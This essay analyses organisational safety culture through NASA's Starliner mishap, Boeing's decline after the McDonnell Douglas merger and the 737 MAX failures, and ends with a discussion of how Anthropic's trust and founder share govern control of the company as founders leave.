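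These findings rest largely on what anonymous interviewees remembered and felt after a mission they knew had gone badly. The report also found that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout the flight. Isaacman, who presented the findings, had reasons to be harsh, since he was criticising his predecessors and had flown twice in SpaceX's capsule as a private astronaut. But the team had finished its work before he took office.

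The team also recommended classifying the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. This category includes the two shuttle disasters, but also some losses of control in flight and any accident that costs at least $2 million. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman put the cost of the Starliner mishap at about 100 times that threshold.

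The inspector general's office found that NASA took 21 months to apply the mishap label, partly because its reporting rules were ambiguous. The delay mattered because a mishap classification requires an independent investigation and makes clear who is in charge of it. Charles Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said a prompt decision would have greatly improved communication about the crew's return. NASA's mild labels for the O-ring and foam problems had likewise determined how much work engineers did on those problems.

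### The decision to bring Starliner back empty

Some of the safeguards worked. The investigators praised the decision to dock, because backing away or returning to Earth immediately could have made the thruster problems worse. During the weeks of argument that followed, engineers with independent technical authority, the station programme and flight operations staff all felt that the programme's leaders were ignoring them, but they pressed their case until senior officials intervened and required more analysis. Changes to Boeing's team also made the discussions more productive.

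The reforms made after Columbia succeeded here by one test, whether an objection still stops work. Two decades later, engineers outside the programme helped change a decision that its leaders seemed to have already made. But the reforms did not stop the launch, even though the thruster problem was already known. SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* adds that engineers had discovered a helium leak and a "design vulnerability" shortly before liftoff, and that NASA and Boeing went ahead anyway.

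Saying no was also much easier in 2024 than in 2003. SpaceX had a working capsule, and refusing meant a long stay in orbit for the crew and embarrassment for Boeing. Columbia's managers believed they could do nothing about a damaged wing, so they had less reason to find out whether it was damaged. Having a second supplier thus helped protect the Starliner crew, even though the wish to keep two suppliers had encouraged NASA to fly Starliner.

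Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one to control the capsule's rotation around that axis. According to the investigators, a crew would have died if that one had failed too. It kept working and Starliner landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip. NASA was still right to bring the capsule back without them, because a safe landing is poor evidence of a safety margin, as it was with the shuttle.

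### How far drift explains the record

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that drift is not inevitable, citing aircraft carriers and the Navy's nuclear programmes. SUBSAFE, which grew complacent and then recovered, fits a weaker version of the view, that standards slip unless somebody keeps restoring them. From 1996 the Navy's reactor programme taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

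The board also drew on normal accident theory, which is more pessimistic. It holds that very complex technology will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw, even in a careful organisation, so some accidents can happen without any drift. The theory fits the O-ring and foam failures poorly, because engineers had seen both problems many times.

A more damaging objection is that investigators can find drift before any accident. The shuttle flew with thousands of waivers, and if a different part had failed, investigators could have told an equally convincing story about that part. As with the cancelled risk meeting before the Snorre A blowout, nobody has a good count of how often organisations accept similar departures from their standards without harm.

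In 2002, a few months before the Columbia accident, NASA stopped flying the shuttle while it dealt with cracks in the fuel lines. The agency still accepted a costly delay when engineers had classified a problem as a threat to the vehicle. Vaughan's theory explains this better than a general decline in care does, because the grounding suggests that the danger lay in problems NASA had already labelled as minor.

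Zimmerman objects that NASA gave SpaceX much the same freedom it gave Boeing on Starliner, and SpaceX built a capsule that works. He concludes that NASA should buy from better companies instead of supervising all of them more closely. The comparison shows that light oversight doesn't always lead to failure, and SpaceX's record suggests that Boeing's engineering made a large difference. But NASA had to find out which supplier was weaker, and it found out during a flight with two people on board.

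### Starliner's next flight

A week after the report came out, NASA replaced the heads of its space operations directorate and the Commercial Crew Program. Ken Bowersox retired, Steve Stich moved to another programme, and their deputies took over temporarily. Bowersox had been aboard the space station when Columbia broke up. If the investigators were right about the leadership in 2024, personal memory of an accident is not enough to prevent the same problems. The Columbia board had warned that resignations and transfers would not solve those problems.

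Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that NASA has also clarified who decides what during a mission, and created a team to check that the propulsion system is fully qualified before it flies. Boeing's mission managers now work directly with NASA's. By June 2026, the safety panel had reported good progress on closing 22 of the 28 anomalies from the flight, but the overheating around the thrusters was still holding up the next launch.

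NASA is trying to rebuild its own engineering skills while losing people. Isaacman has said the agency relies too much on outside engineers and has "lost muscle memory". SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* describes the panel's 2025 annual report, in which the panel warned that budget cuts would shrink the staff to its smallest size since 1960. The panel feared that NASA was losing the technical oversight it needs for its Moon missions and the station's final years. It also wants technical authority to be adequately funded and staffed, and protected from cost and schedule pressure. In June its chair, Susan Helms, said the station's margin for managing risk had fallen to "an alarming level".

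The wish for a second supplier distorted decisions in 2024, and it is as strong as ever. SpaceX plans to retire its capsule within a few years, and the space station is due to close around 2030. According to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026), NASA will spend another $359 million on Starliner and does not expect to put astronauts in it before 2028. As of September, it planned to fly the capsule first with only cargo, in December or January.

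That flight is a chance to look for drift before an accident instead of after one. Isaacman has promised that no crew will fly until engineers understand and correct the causes of the thruster failures. If NASA drops that condition after a successful cargo flight, it will repeat the reasoning it used for the O-rings, even if every later crew comes home safely.

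## Did the McDonnell Douglas merger cause Boeing's decline?

By 2024, when Boeing's Starliner returned without its crew, many people already blamed the company's troubles on its 1997 purchase of McDonnell Douglas, a struggling rival. In this account, McDonnell Douglas managers took over and put Boeing's share price ahead of its aircraft. This is probably the best-known story of a merger ruining an engineering culture, and much of it is true. But the merger came 21 years before the first 737 MAX crash, and Boeing had four chief executives in that time.

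### The case against the merger

Cynthia Cole was a test and systems engineer at Boeing for 32 years and led the engineers' union. In a January 2020 WBUR radio programme, *For Boeing, A New CEO*, she described a veto much like the one at the valve company. She had to sign the paperwork before an aircraft flew, and if she wasn't ready to sign, she waited until her team had fixed the problem. She said the company began to change after the merger.

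Boeing was the buyer, but several McDonnell Douglas executives took powerful posts in the combined company. Harry Stonecipher, McDonnell Douglas's chief executive, became Boeing's president, second only to chief executive Phil Condit. Useem (2000), in *Boeing VS. Boeing*, reported a joke going round Seattle that "McDonnell Douglas bought Boeing with Boeing's money". In a 1998 speech, Stonecipher called Boeing "arrogant" and its past financial performance "absolutely dismal". Management adopted the slogan "Less family, more team".

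In early 1999 Boeing sent everyone with a management job code to a class on shareholder value, according to The Lean Thinker's *Boeing* (2024), whose author attended. The class taught managers to judge decisions by return on net assets, which is roughly profit divided by the value of the factories, equipment and stock needed to earn it. For example, a division that earns $10 million a year on $100 million of assets has a return of 10 per cent. If it sells a $50 million factory and buys the parts from a supplier instead, its profit might fall to $7 million, but its return would rise to 14 per cent. A manager judged by this measure has a reason to outsource even when doing so lowers the company's profit.

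In February 2000 the engineers began a 40-day strike that delayed at least 50 aircraft. They wanted respect and more interesting work as well as better benefits, and their leader said they were "fighting to save Boeing". The next year Condit moved the headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, away from the people who designed the airliners. Useem later argued in The Atlantic that this move put Boeing on course for disaster, according to Intelligent Aerospace's *The long-forgotten flight that sent Boeing off course* (2019).

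Leon Grunberg, a sociologist who has co-written two books on Boeing's workforce, told WBUR that two airliners show the practical effect. The 777, launched in 1995, took five years and about $5 billion. Its designers and manufacturing workers sat together, and problems came up early. Boeing began designing the 787 in 2003 and handed key parts, including the wings, to suppliers to cut costs and share the risk. The 787 arrived more than three years late, and Grunberg put its cost at up to $32 billion. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires.

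Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon. *Boeing's Decline Traced to Decades of Catering to Shareholders Above All Others* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024), which summarizes the whole argument, adds that Boeing had paid its shareholders $68 billion since 2010 instead of investing in new aircraft.

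### What Stonecipher and the staff said

Critics often quote Stonecipher as admitting that he meant to change Boeing's culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He said this to the Chicago Tribune, which published it on 29 February 2004. In his next sentence, he said that Boeing "is a great engineering firm", but that people invest in a company to make money. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes him in full, but also prints the remark as a pull quote without the second sentence.

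The missing sentence makes him sound less contemptuous of engineers, but he still admits that he set out to change the culture. He was speaking more than six years after the merger and had recently become chief executive, so he had reason to take credit for a transformation. His words are good evidence of what he wanted, but not of how far he succeeded or whether engineers stopped objecting to unsafe work.

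The other popular quotation comes from a 2003 review by the Ethical Leadership Group, a consulting firm. Boeing's board commissioned the review after investigators found that Boeing managers had obtained Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during a rocket competition. The consultants wrote that employees "almost universally pine for the good old days" before the merger, according to The Daily Herald's *Boeing told to beef up ethics efforts* (2003). They added that many employees blamed any problem on people from one of the other merged companies, much as the students in Weber and Camerer's experiment blamed each other.

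Consultants reviewing Boeing's ethics programme met more than 1,000 employees, according to Boeing (2003). They rated the programme well above average, but said many employees believed the company did not encourage candour, a problem they also saw at many other large firms. A parallel review led by former senator Warren Rudman found no systemic failure. In the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Needs Stronger Ethics Program, Report Says*, one critic called the release of Rudman's report "a cynical stunt".

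The review is convincing evidence that staff resented the merger, but weaker evidence that they had spoken more freely before it, because the consultants had no comparable interviews from the early 1990s. The figures Useem cites from Boeing's own surveys also date from after the merger: 61 per cent of employees rated Boeing favourably as a place to work in 1998 and only 39 per cent in 2000. The fall came amid heavy job cuts and a strike. By July 2004 morale was improving, with Stonecipher in charge, according to The Daily Herald's *Stonecipher's style helps Boeing* (2004).

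### When Boeing made the decisions

| Date | Decision or event | Chief executive | Timing relative to the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Boeing begins a drive to simplify production and cut costs | Frank Shrontz | Three years before |
| October 1997 | The 737 and 747 lines stop for 25 days | Phil Condit | Two months after, with earlier causes |
| 1999 | Managers learn to put shareholder value first | Condit | Two years after |
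| 2001 | Headquarters moves to Chicago | Condit | Four years after |
| 2003–2005 | Boeing plans the 787 around suppliers and sells its Wichita fuselage plant | Condit, then Harry Stonecipher | Six to eight years after |
| 2011 | Boeing decides to put new engines on the 737 | Jim McNerney | 14 years after |
| 2013–2019 | Boeing spends $43.1 billion buying back shares | McNerney, then Dennis Muilenburg | 16 to 22 years after |
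| 2016 | Engineers make the MAX's new flight control software more powerful | Muilenburg | 19 years after |
| September 2023 | Workers leave four bolts out of a door plug | Dave Calhoun | 26 years after |

Boeing was in trouble before Stonecipher arrived. Useem describes factories that used a numbering system from the Second World War, in which changing one part of a 737's landing gear meant renumbering 464 pages of drawings. Ron Woodard, who ran the airliner business, began replacing this system in 1994. He also sold aircraft at deep discounts, apparently expecting the new system to cut costs by a quarter. Boeing then tried to double output while it was still changing systems, and production stalled. The company lost $178 million in 1997, its first annual loss in half a century.

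This failure was the work of people who had made their careers at Boeing, and it gave Stonecipher a strong argument for change. Some of the changes also improved the work. Laser-guided assembly spared workers on the 747 from having to trim panels that didn't fit, and the labour needed for a new 737 fell from as much as 30,000 hours to 6,500.

Condit rose through Boeing, not McDonnell Douglas. He had joined the company in 1965 and led the development of the 777. He told Useem, "I don't believe I could have done it without someone like Harry [Stonecipher]." The Daily Herald's *Condit's mission to transform Boeing hits some turbulence* also presents the choice of a new headquarters as Condit's. Stonecipher lasted longer than Schein would have expected of an outsider, probably because Condit wanted his help.

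The financial ideas did not come only from McDonnell Douglas either. Stonecipher had spent 26 years at General Electric before his three at McDonnell Douglas. Debby Hopkins, the finance chief who taught Boeing's managers about return on assets, came from General Motors. McNerney was another General Electric veteran. These ideas were common among large American companies in the 1990s and would probably have reached Boeing without the merger. But the merger brought them sooner. It also gave Stonecipher a senior post at Boeing and, according to Grunberg, one of the largest shareholdings in the company.

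The Seattle Times' *New bottom line is retirement* (2002) reports that Stonecipher left in June 2002, praised by investors for his focus on profits. He came back as chief executive in December 2003 and left for good in March 2005. A comment in Aviation Week's *With Stonecipher Gone, Boeing's Culture Clash Will Fade* suggested that the culture clash might end. If Stonecipher and Condit had been the only cause of Boeing's decline, the company should have recovered before it designed the MAX.

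Boeing had safety failures before the 1997 merger. A faulty repair by its technicians led to the 1985 crash of a Japan Air Lines 747, which killed 520 people. A rudder defect in the 737 probably caused crashes in 1991 and 1994 that killed a total of 157. People who idealize the old Boeing may be right about its engineering, but they tend to leave out these accidents.

### Airbus, buybacks and the choice of the MAX

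In December 2010 Airbus announced new engines for its A320, the 737's main competitor, and promised fuel savings of up to 15 per cent. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees a month later that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. He favoured an entirely new aircraft. That spring the head of American Airlines called McNerney to say that his company was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By July Boeing had reversed its position, and American agreed to buy 100 of the re-engined 737s.

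Putting new engines on the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design, according to an industry analyst cited by the House committee. Boeing's decision to do so is weak evidence of cultural decline, because Airbus had just made the same choice for its own aircraft. Any chief executive would have found it hard to spend the rest of the decade designing a new airliner while a loyal customer left. Boeing made the fatal mistakes later, when it carried out the decision.

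McMillan's *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline* gives more weight to share buybacks, which accelerated from 2013. Boeing had already chosen the cheaper aircraft by then, so buybacks can't explain that choice unless the same priorities lay behind both. The buybacks may have taken money from testing and safety analysis, as the economist William Lazonick has argued, but nobody has published budgets that would show it.

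One contract suggests that lack of cash was not the main problem. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training to fly the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, less than 1 per cent of what it spent on share buybacks from 2013 to 2019. Boeing could have afforded this, but it had made avoiding simulator training a design goal, and people throughout the programme were working to meet it.

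### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX's larger engines could make its nose pitch up too far in some extreme manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover.

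In an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House committee held five hearings, obtained about 600,000 pages of records, and conducted two dozen official interviews. They blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and grossly insufficient oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

Boeing had several chances to catch the fault. In November 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance says pilots should respond within four seconds. Engineers recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. In 2016 they gave MCAS more power at low speeds, but did not reanalyse what would happen if it failed. That June one employee raised the danger of false sensor readings,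 and another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. Colleagues dismissed both concerns.

Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, approved the more powerful version without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had struggled. In Leveson's terms, he was controlling a system without an accurate picture of it. He relied on engineers he did not supervise. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he told the committee.

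Some writers, including William Langewiesche, put more of the blame on airlines that employed poorly prepared pilots. DSHR's Blog (2019) discusses his article alongside Maureen Tkacik's attack on Boeing's managers. Better pilots might have saved one of the flights, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and its own test pilot, who had far more experience of the aircraft, had reacted too slowly in the simulator.

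The congressional committee's documents are strong evidence of what Boeing's staff did between 2012 and 2018. Its evidence about the merger is much weaker, because it comes from press articles and from current and former employees who chose to contact the committee. Those employees described a slow but dramatic shift from engineering to finance. They may be right, but people who thought Boeing had hardly changed had little reason to come forward.

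### Certification by Boeing's own employees

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. In 2009 Boeing began operating under a broader arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. Under it, Boeing chose the representatives who acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing's managers.

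At least four of these representatives knew about the test pilot's slow response, and none told the FAA. Another representative dealt with an alert meant to warn pilots when the MAX's two angle sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing reported internally that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, and the representative agreed to wait until 2020 for a software fix. Boeing did not tell the airlines until after the first crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

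Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35 per cent of Boeing employees in an FAA survey after the crashes raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. The finding is worrying, but there is no comparable figure from before 1997 or before 2009.

Regulators and Congress chose to expand delegation, so it is a separate cause from the merger, though the two could make each other worse. Delegation works if the company's engineers are willing to deliver bad news and their managers will accept it. The more the FAA delegated, the more the safety of Boeing's aircraft depended on Boeing's culture, so any harm the merger had done to that culture mattered more in 2016 than it would have in 1997.

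### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX was climbing through 14,830 feet when a door plug tore off. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an exit the airline doesn't need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were already missing when the plane left the factory.

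Workers at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug on 18 September 2023 so that others could repair rivets, and someone closed it the next day. Boeing's rules required a record whenever workers removed a part that inspectors had already accepted. Nobody made one, so nobody knew to inspect the plug. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), none of the specialists trained for this job was at work when someone closed the plug.

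*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (NTSB, 2025) concluded that Boeing had failed to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for workers to follow the rule, rather than treating the failure as one worker's lapse. The instructions were long and hard to use, and Boeing had known for at least ten years that people were not following them. Managers had also failed to adjust as the workforce became less experienced. The FAA had accepted corrective actions that did not work, and its inspectors had no good way to spot a recurring problem.

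It is very hard to trace these bolts back to the 1997 merger. If 10 per cent of staff left each year and were replaced, about 6 per cent of the 1997 staff would still have been there in 2023. The merger could have affected the factory through hiring, training budgets and supplier contracts, but each of those also reflects decisions by later managers. A more recent cause is the pandemic, during which Boeing shed many experienced workers before trying to raise production again.

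### How well the six views fit

The leadership view fits the first years after the merger best. Stonecipher used almost every mechanism on Schein's list. He asked about cash every day, pushed out managers who missed their targets and changed what the company rewarded. The view fits less well as a claim that Boeing needed an engineer in charge, because Condit was a noted aerodynamicist and Muilenburg, who ran the company during both MAX crashes, was also an engineer.

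Boeing's record only partly supports the idea that the workforce carries the culture and that damage follows when people leave. In 2000, engineers and other staff in Seattle were leaving at double the normal rate, and inexperience contributed to the door plug failure. But inexperience does not explain MCAS, because Boeing's engineers found the danger and their objections failed to stop the work.

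That failure fits the view that reporting lines matter, since the employees who certified the MAX answered to the company selling it. The door plug is harder to explain this way, because Boeing had a sensible rule about removing parts that its staff often failed to follow over ten years. When workers can't easily use a rule, managers think they have more control than they do.

Ownership and pay explain why cost and schedule mattered so much at Boeing, and they fit the timing of the buybacks better than the merger does. But Airbus is also publicly traded, and it too rushed to re-engine an old aircraft. Investor pressure therefore can't fully explain Boeing's decline unless Airbus had some protection that Boeing lacked.

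The airlines were expert customers in some respects, but they used their influence to demand low fuel bills and little training. They could hardly challenge a system that Boeing had not told their pilots about. The tanker that Boeing sold to the US Air Force had its own version of MCAS, which compared two sensors. This may show what a customer with its own engineers can obtain, although the tanker had different needs.

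Drift explains well both the ten years of missing removal records and the "catastrophic" test result that engineers kept copying into documents without acting on it. Both resemble NASA's acceptance of damaged O-rings. On this view, the merger matters mainly because it added pressure on a company that would have needed constant correction anyway.

The evidence suggests that the merger sped up a change Boeing's leaders had already begun and made it harsher, but did not cause the company's decline by itself. It probably contributed to the outsourcing of the 787. The decisions of McNerney and his successors, the race with Airbus and weak FAA oversight were more direct causes of the MAX crashes and the door plug failure.

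### Boeing's attempts to recover

In 2019, after the second crash, Boeing changed its reporting lines so that engineers answered to the company's chief engineer instead of the business leaders of each programme. It also created a product safety office, first headed by Beth Pasztor, who had until then run the unit that certified aircraft for the FAA. She therefore knew the system well but had also been responsible for part of it. The door plug failure four years later is weak evidence about whether the reform worked, because it began with factory workers and a missing record, whereas the new reporting lines applied to engineers.

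A better test came in February 2024, when an expert panel finished reviewing Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the FAA to set up the panel, which studied more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, held over 250 interviews, and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. According to Fortune (2024), the panel thought Boeing had reduced the likelihood of retaliation against employees who raised safety concerns, but that the new structure "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur". The panel did not investigate particular accidents, so it could not say whether retaliation had helped to cause one.

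Kelly Ortberg became chief executive in August 2024. In June 2025, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that he had made many safety improvements but that Boeing needed to do more (OPB, 2025). Ortberg also introduced the new company values, which Hopkins criticises as a way to change a culture.

Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of employees surveyed in November 2025 were proud to work there, up 12 per cent in nine months. Answers improved on every question repeated from the earlier survey, though staff still wanted leaders to spend more time on the factory floor and teams to help each other more. Boeing noted that pride was approaching its pre-pandemic level, but pride was also high when the company was designing and selling the MAX. Pride may help Boeing keep experienced people, but it doesn't show whether an engineer can stop a delivery.

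In December 2025 Boeing completed another merger, buying back most of Spirit AeroSystems, the company formed from the Wichita plant it had sold in 2005. Spirit built the MAX's fuselages, including the one whose faulty rivets led workers to open the door plug. Boeing can now fix such faults at the plant instead of arguing with a supplier about who should pay. But if 10 per cent of the plant's staff left each year, only about one in eight of its former Boeing employees would have remained after 20 years. For most of the other staff, Boeing is a new employer with its own standards for when work is finished.

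Boeing is combining the two workforces while it raises production. In November 2026 its safety chief, Don Ruhmann, warned against relying on dashboards and reports, because "the hard information surfaces first" on the factory floor. He said employees would keep speaking up if they felt heard, respected and protected. A day earlier, the airliner division had announced it would cut 5 per cent of its jobs because output was rising more gradually than planned (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026). The cuts may do little harm if they spare inspectors and experienced mechanics, but otherwise Boeing will repeat the loss of experience that the NTSB has just criticised.

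Boeing has not launched an all-new airliner since the 787 in 2004. Aviation Week's *Why Boeing’s CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'* (2026) reports that Ortberg expects the next single-aisle one to be delayed. Waiting may be wise while the factories recover, but each year of delay leaves fewer engineers who have taken a new airliner from a blank sheet to its first flight.

### Records that could settle the question

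Boeing probably holds much of the evidence that outsiders lack. Cole recalled that engineers had to document every step of their process. The most useful records would show how often an engineer's refusal to sign stopped work between about 1990 and 2019. If refusals became less effective in 1995, the cost drive would be a more likely cause than the merger. If they became less effective between 1998 and 2001, starting in departments that gained McDonnell Douglas managers, the common account that blames the merger would be much stronger. A sharp change after 2011 would point to McNerney and the race to build the MAX.

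Researchers could also compare Boeing's sites, because some kept their old managers for years after the merger while others replaced them quickly. All faced the same airlines and the same share price. Defects per aircraft would be a useful measure if every site recorded them the same way.

Airbus is another useful comparison because it sold similar aircraft to the same customers without absorbing McDonnell Douglas. Researchers could judge how much of Boeing's behaviour came from competition by studying the objections Airbus engineers raised during the A320's re-engining. Boeing's board papers from before August 1997 would be just as valuable, because they might show whether Condit already planned to run Boeing more like a business and wanted Stonecipher for that reason.

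## Who controls frontier AI developers when founders leave or companies merge

Boeing's engineers had no legal way to preserve the company's old priorities once its board had chosen new leaders. The founders of several frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general AI models, have tried to limit their successors' freedom by writing safety commitments into charters, trusts and purchase agreements. They did so partly because they expected investors or a buyer to want faster releases one day.

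The valve company's founder could put most of the votes into a trust with a duty to keep the valves safe. The next chief executive would then need the trust's consent to sell the company to a careless rival, but could still promote the engineers who sign off and ignore the one who refuses.

### Anthropic's two controlling shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". No rule sets how much profit the directors should give up, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong.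 The directors therefore have wide discretion, so it matters a great deal who picks them.

Two special shares, neither with any claim on profits, largely determine who controls Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's co-founders holds the other share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

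Anthropic's ordinary shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the votes, and issuing more of them does not dilute the founders' majority (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, but they would keep control after doing so. Anthropic warns that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock, but their shares carry no general vote.

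The new founder share would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (August 2026). The trust dates from 2023, and its lawyers explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that they designed it to gain power over time. It gained the right to elect four directors only in February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

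The trust has been slow to use that right in full. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found in early October that the trust had filled only three of its four seats. Its directors were therefore equal in number to the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. One of the trust's four seats also requires approval from someone besides the trustees, so the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

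### What happens as Anthropic's founders leave

The remaining founders decide by majority how the founder share votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If the founders left one at a time and named no successors, control would change as follows.

| Founders remaining | Founders needed to direct the share | Who elects the three general directors | Who elects the other four |
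|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Founders | Trust |
| 6 | 4 | Founders | Trust |
| 5 | 3 | Founders | Trust |
| 4 | 3 | Founders | Trust |
| 3 | 2 | Founders | Trust |
| 2 or fewer, after 90 days | The share no longer exists | Ordinary shareholders | Trust |

The first departures concentrate power. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, finds it worrying that four people could control the general vote, but after four departures only two would be needed.

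If the remaining founders can't agree, the founder share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. Suppose four founders remain and split two to two on a proposal that 60 per cent of the ordinary votes support. The founder share then also votes 60 per cent in favour, and the proposal passes. A deadlock among the founders therefore lets ordinary shareholders decide a matter they would normally have no say in.

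When the founder share disappears, the last two founders have only their ordinary shares, about 240 million each and probably a few per cent of the vote. The board then divides into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the three general directors are spread across the groups, a hostile investor who won every ordinary vote would need about three years to replace them all, and would still face four directors chosen by the trust.

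This could be a long way off. If each founder had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, it would take about 22 years on average for only two to remain. At 10 per cent, it would take about 11.

Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the founders may also name successors, confidentially and in ranked order. Kelly Johnson also picked his successor, Ben Rich, but Lockheed and the Air Force had years to watch Rich at work, whereas outsiders can't judge a successor whose name is confidential. Lichtenberg describes the 90-day trigger in terms of the original seven, so successors may not count towards the minimum of three. If they do, the founder share could outlast every founder. Mann has been at Anthropic since it began, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he has no part in the founders' vote.

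### When others can overrule the trust

Public shareholders can't overrule the trust, nor can the founders by voting their own share, because that share does not elect the trust's four directors. But the founders and employees can overrule it together, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus. Anthropic created a separate class of stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes on only a few matters. The trust is therefore weakest when staff are united behind the founders, and most secure when they side with the trust or are divided. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

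Investors used to have more power over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written while the trust agreement was still secret, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. The charter in force just before the share sale gave stockholders no way to do this without the trust's consent, so loops concluded that any such power must lie in the trust agreement. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a large majority of investors as able to end the arrangement. Anthropic has since published the agreement, so outsiders can at least examine its terms.

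A trust can also fail because its trustees neglect their duties. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, an outside shareholder suing to enforce the agreement must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the share sale price, that stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon and Google own enough stock, but presumably not the relevant voting shares. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have their own rights to enforce the agreement, so the people best able to make the trust do its duty are mostly its own members and the people it is supposed to check.

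Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who isn't committed to its mission acquires the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but a director who cared mainly about revenue could probably comply with them.

### Whether the trustees know enough to act

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial interest in the company so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. This removes one reason to give in to commercial pressure, but it doesn't give the trustees a reason to look for problems or the knowledge to find them.

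Anthropic executives chose the first trustees, according to a report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Trustees now choose each other by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before choosing a trustee, they must notify a board committee that includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A trustee whose colleagues find her difficult could lose her seat within a year, whereas the Navy's reactor director serves an eight-year term.

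In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Apart from a narrow class of risk reports that need its approval, it can act only by advising or replacing directors. The trustees' defenders could argue that trustees don't have to read test results, because their job is to choose directors who will. One of those directors, Vas Narasimhan, runs the drug company Novartis and sits on the board's safety committee. He knows an industry where regulators can keep a product off the market. But an engineer who fears that a model is unsafe would need to convince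 managers first, or find a way to reach a director or trustee who understood the problem before the release date.

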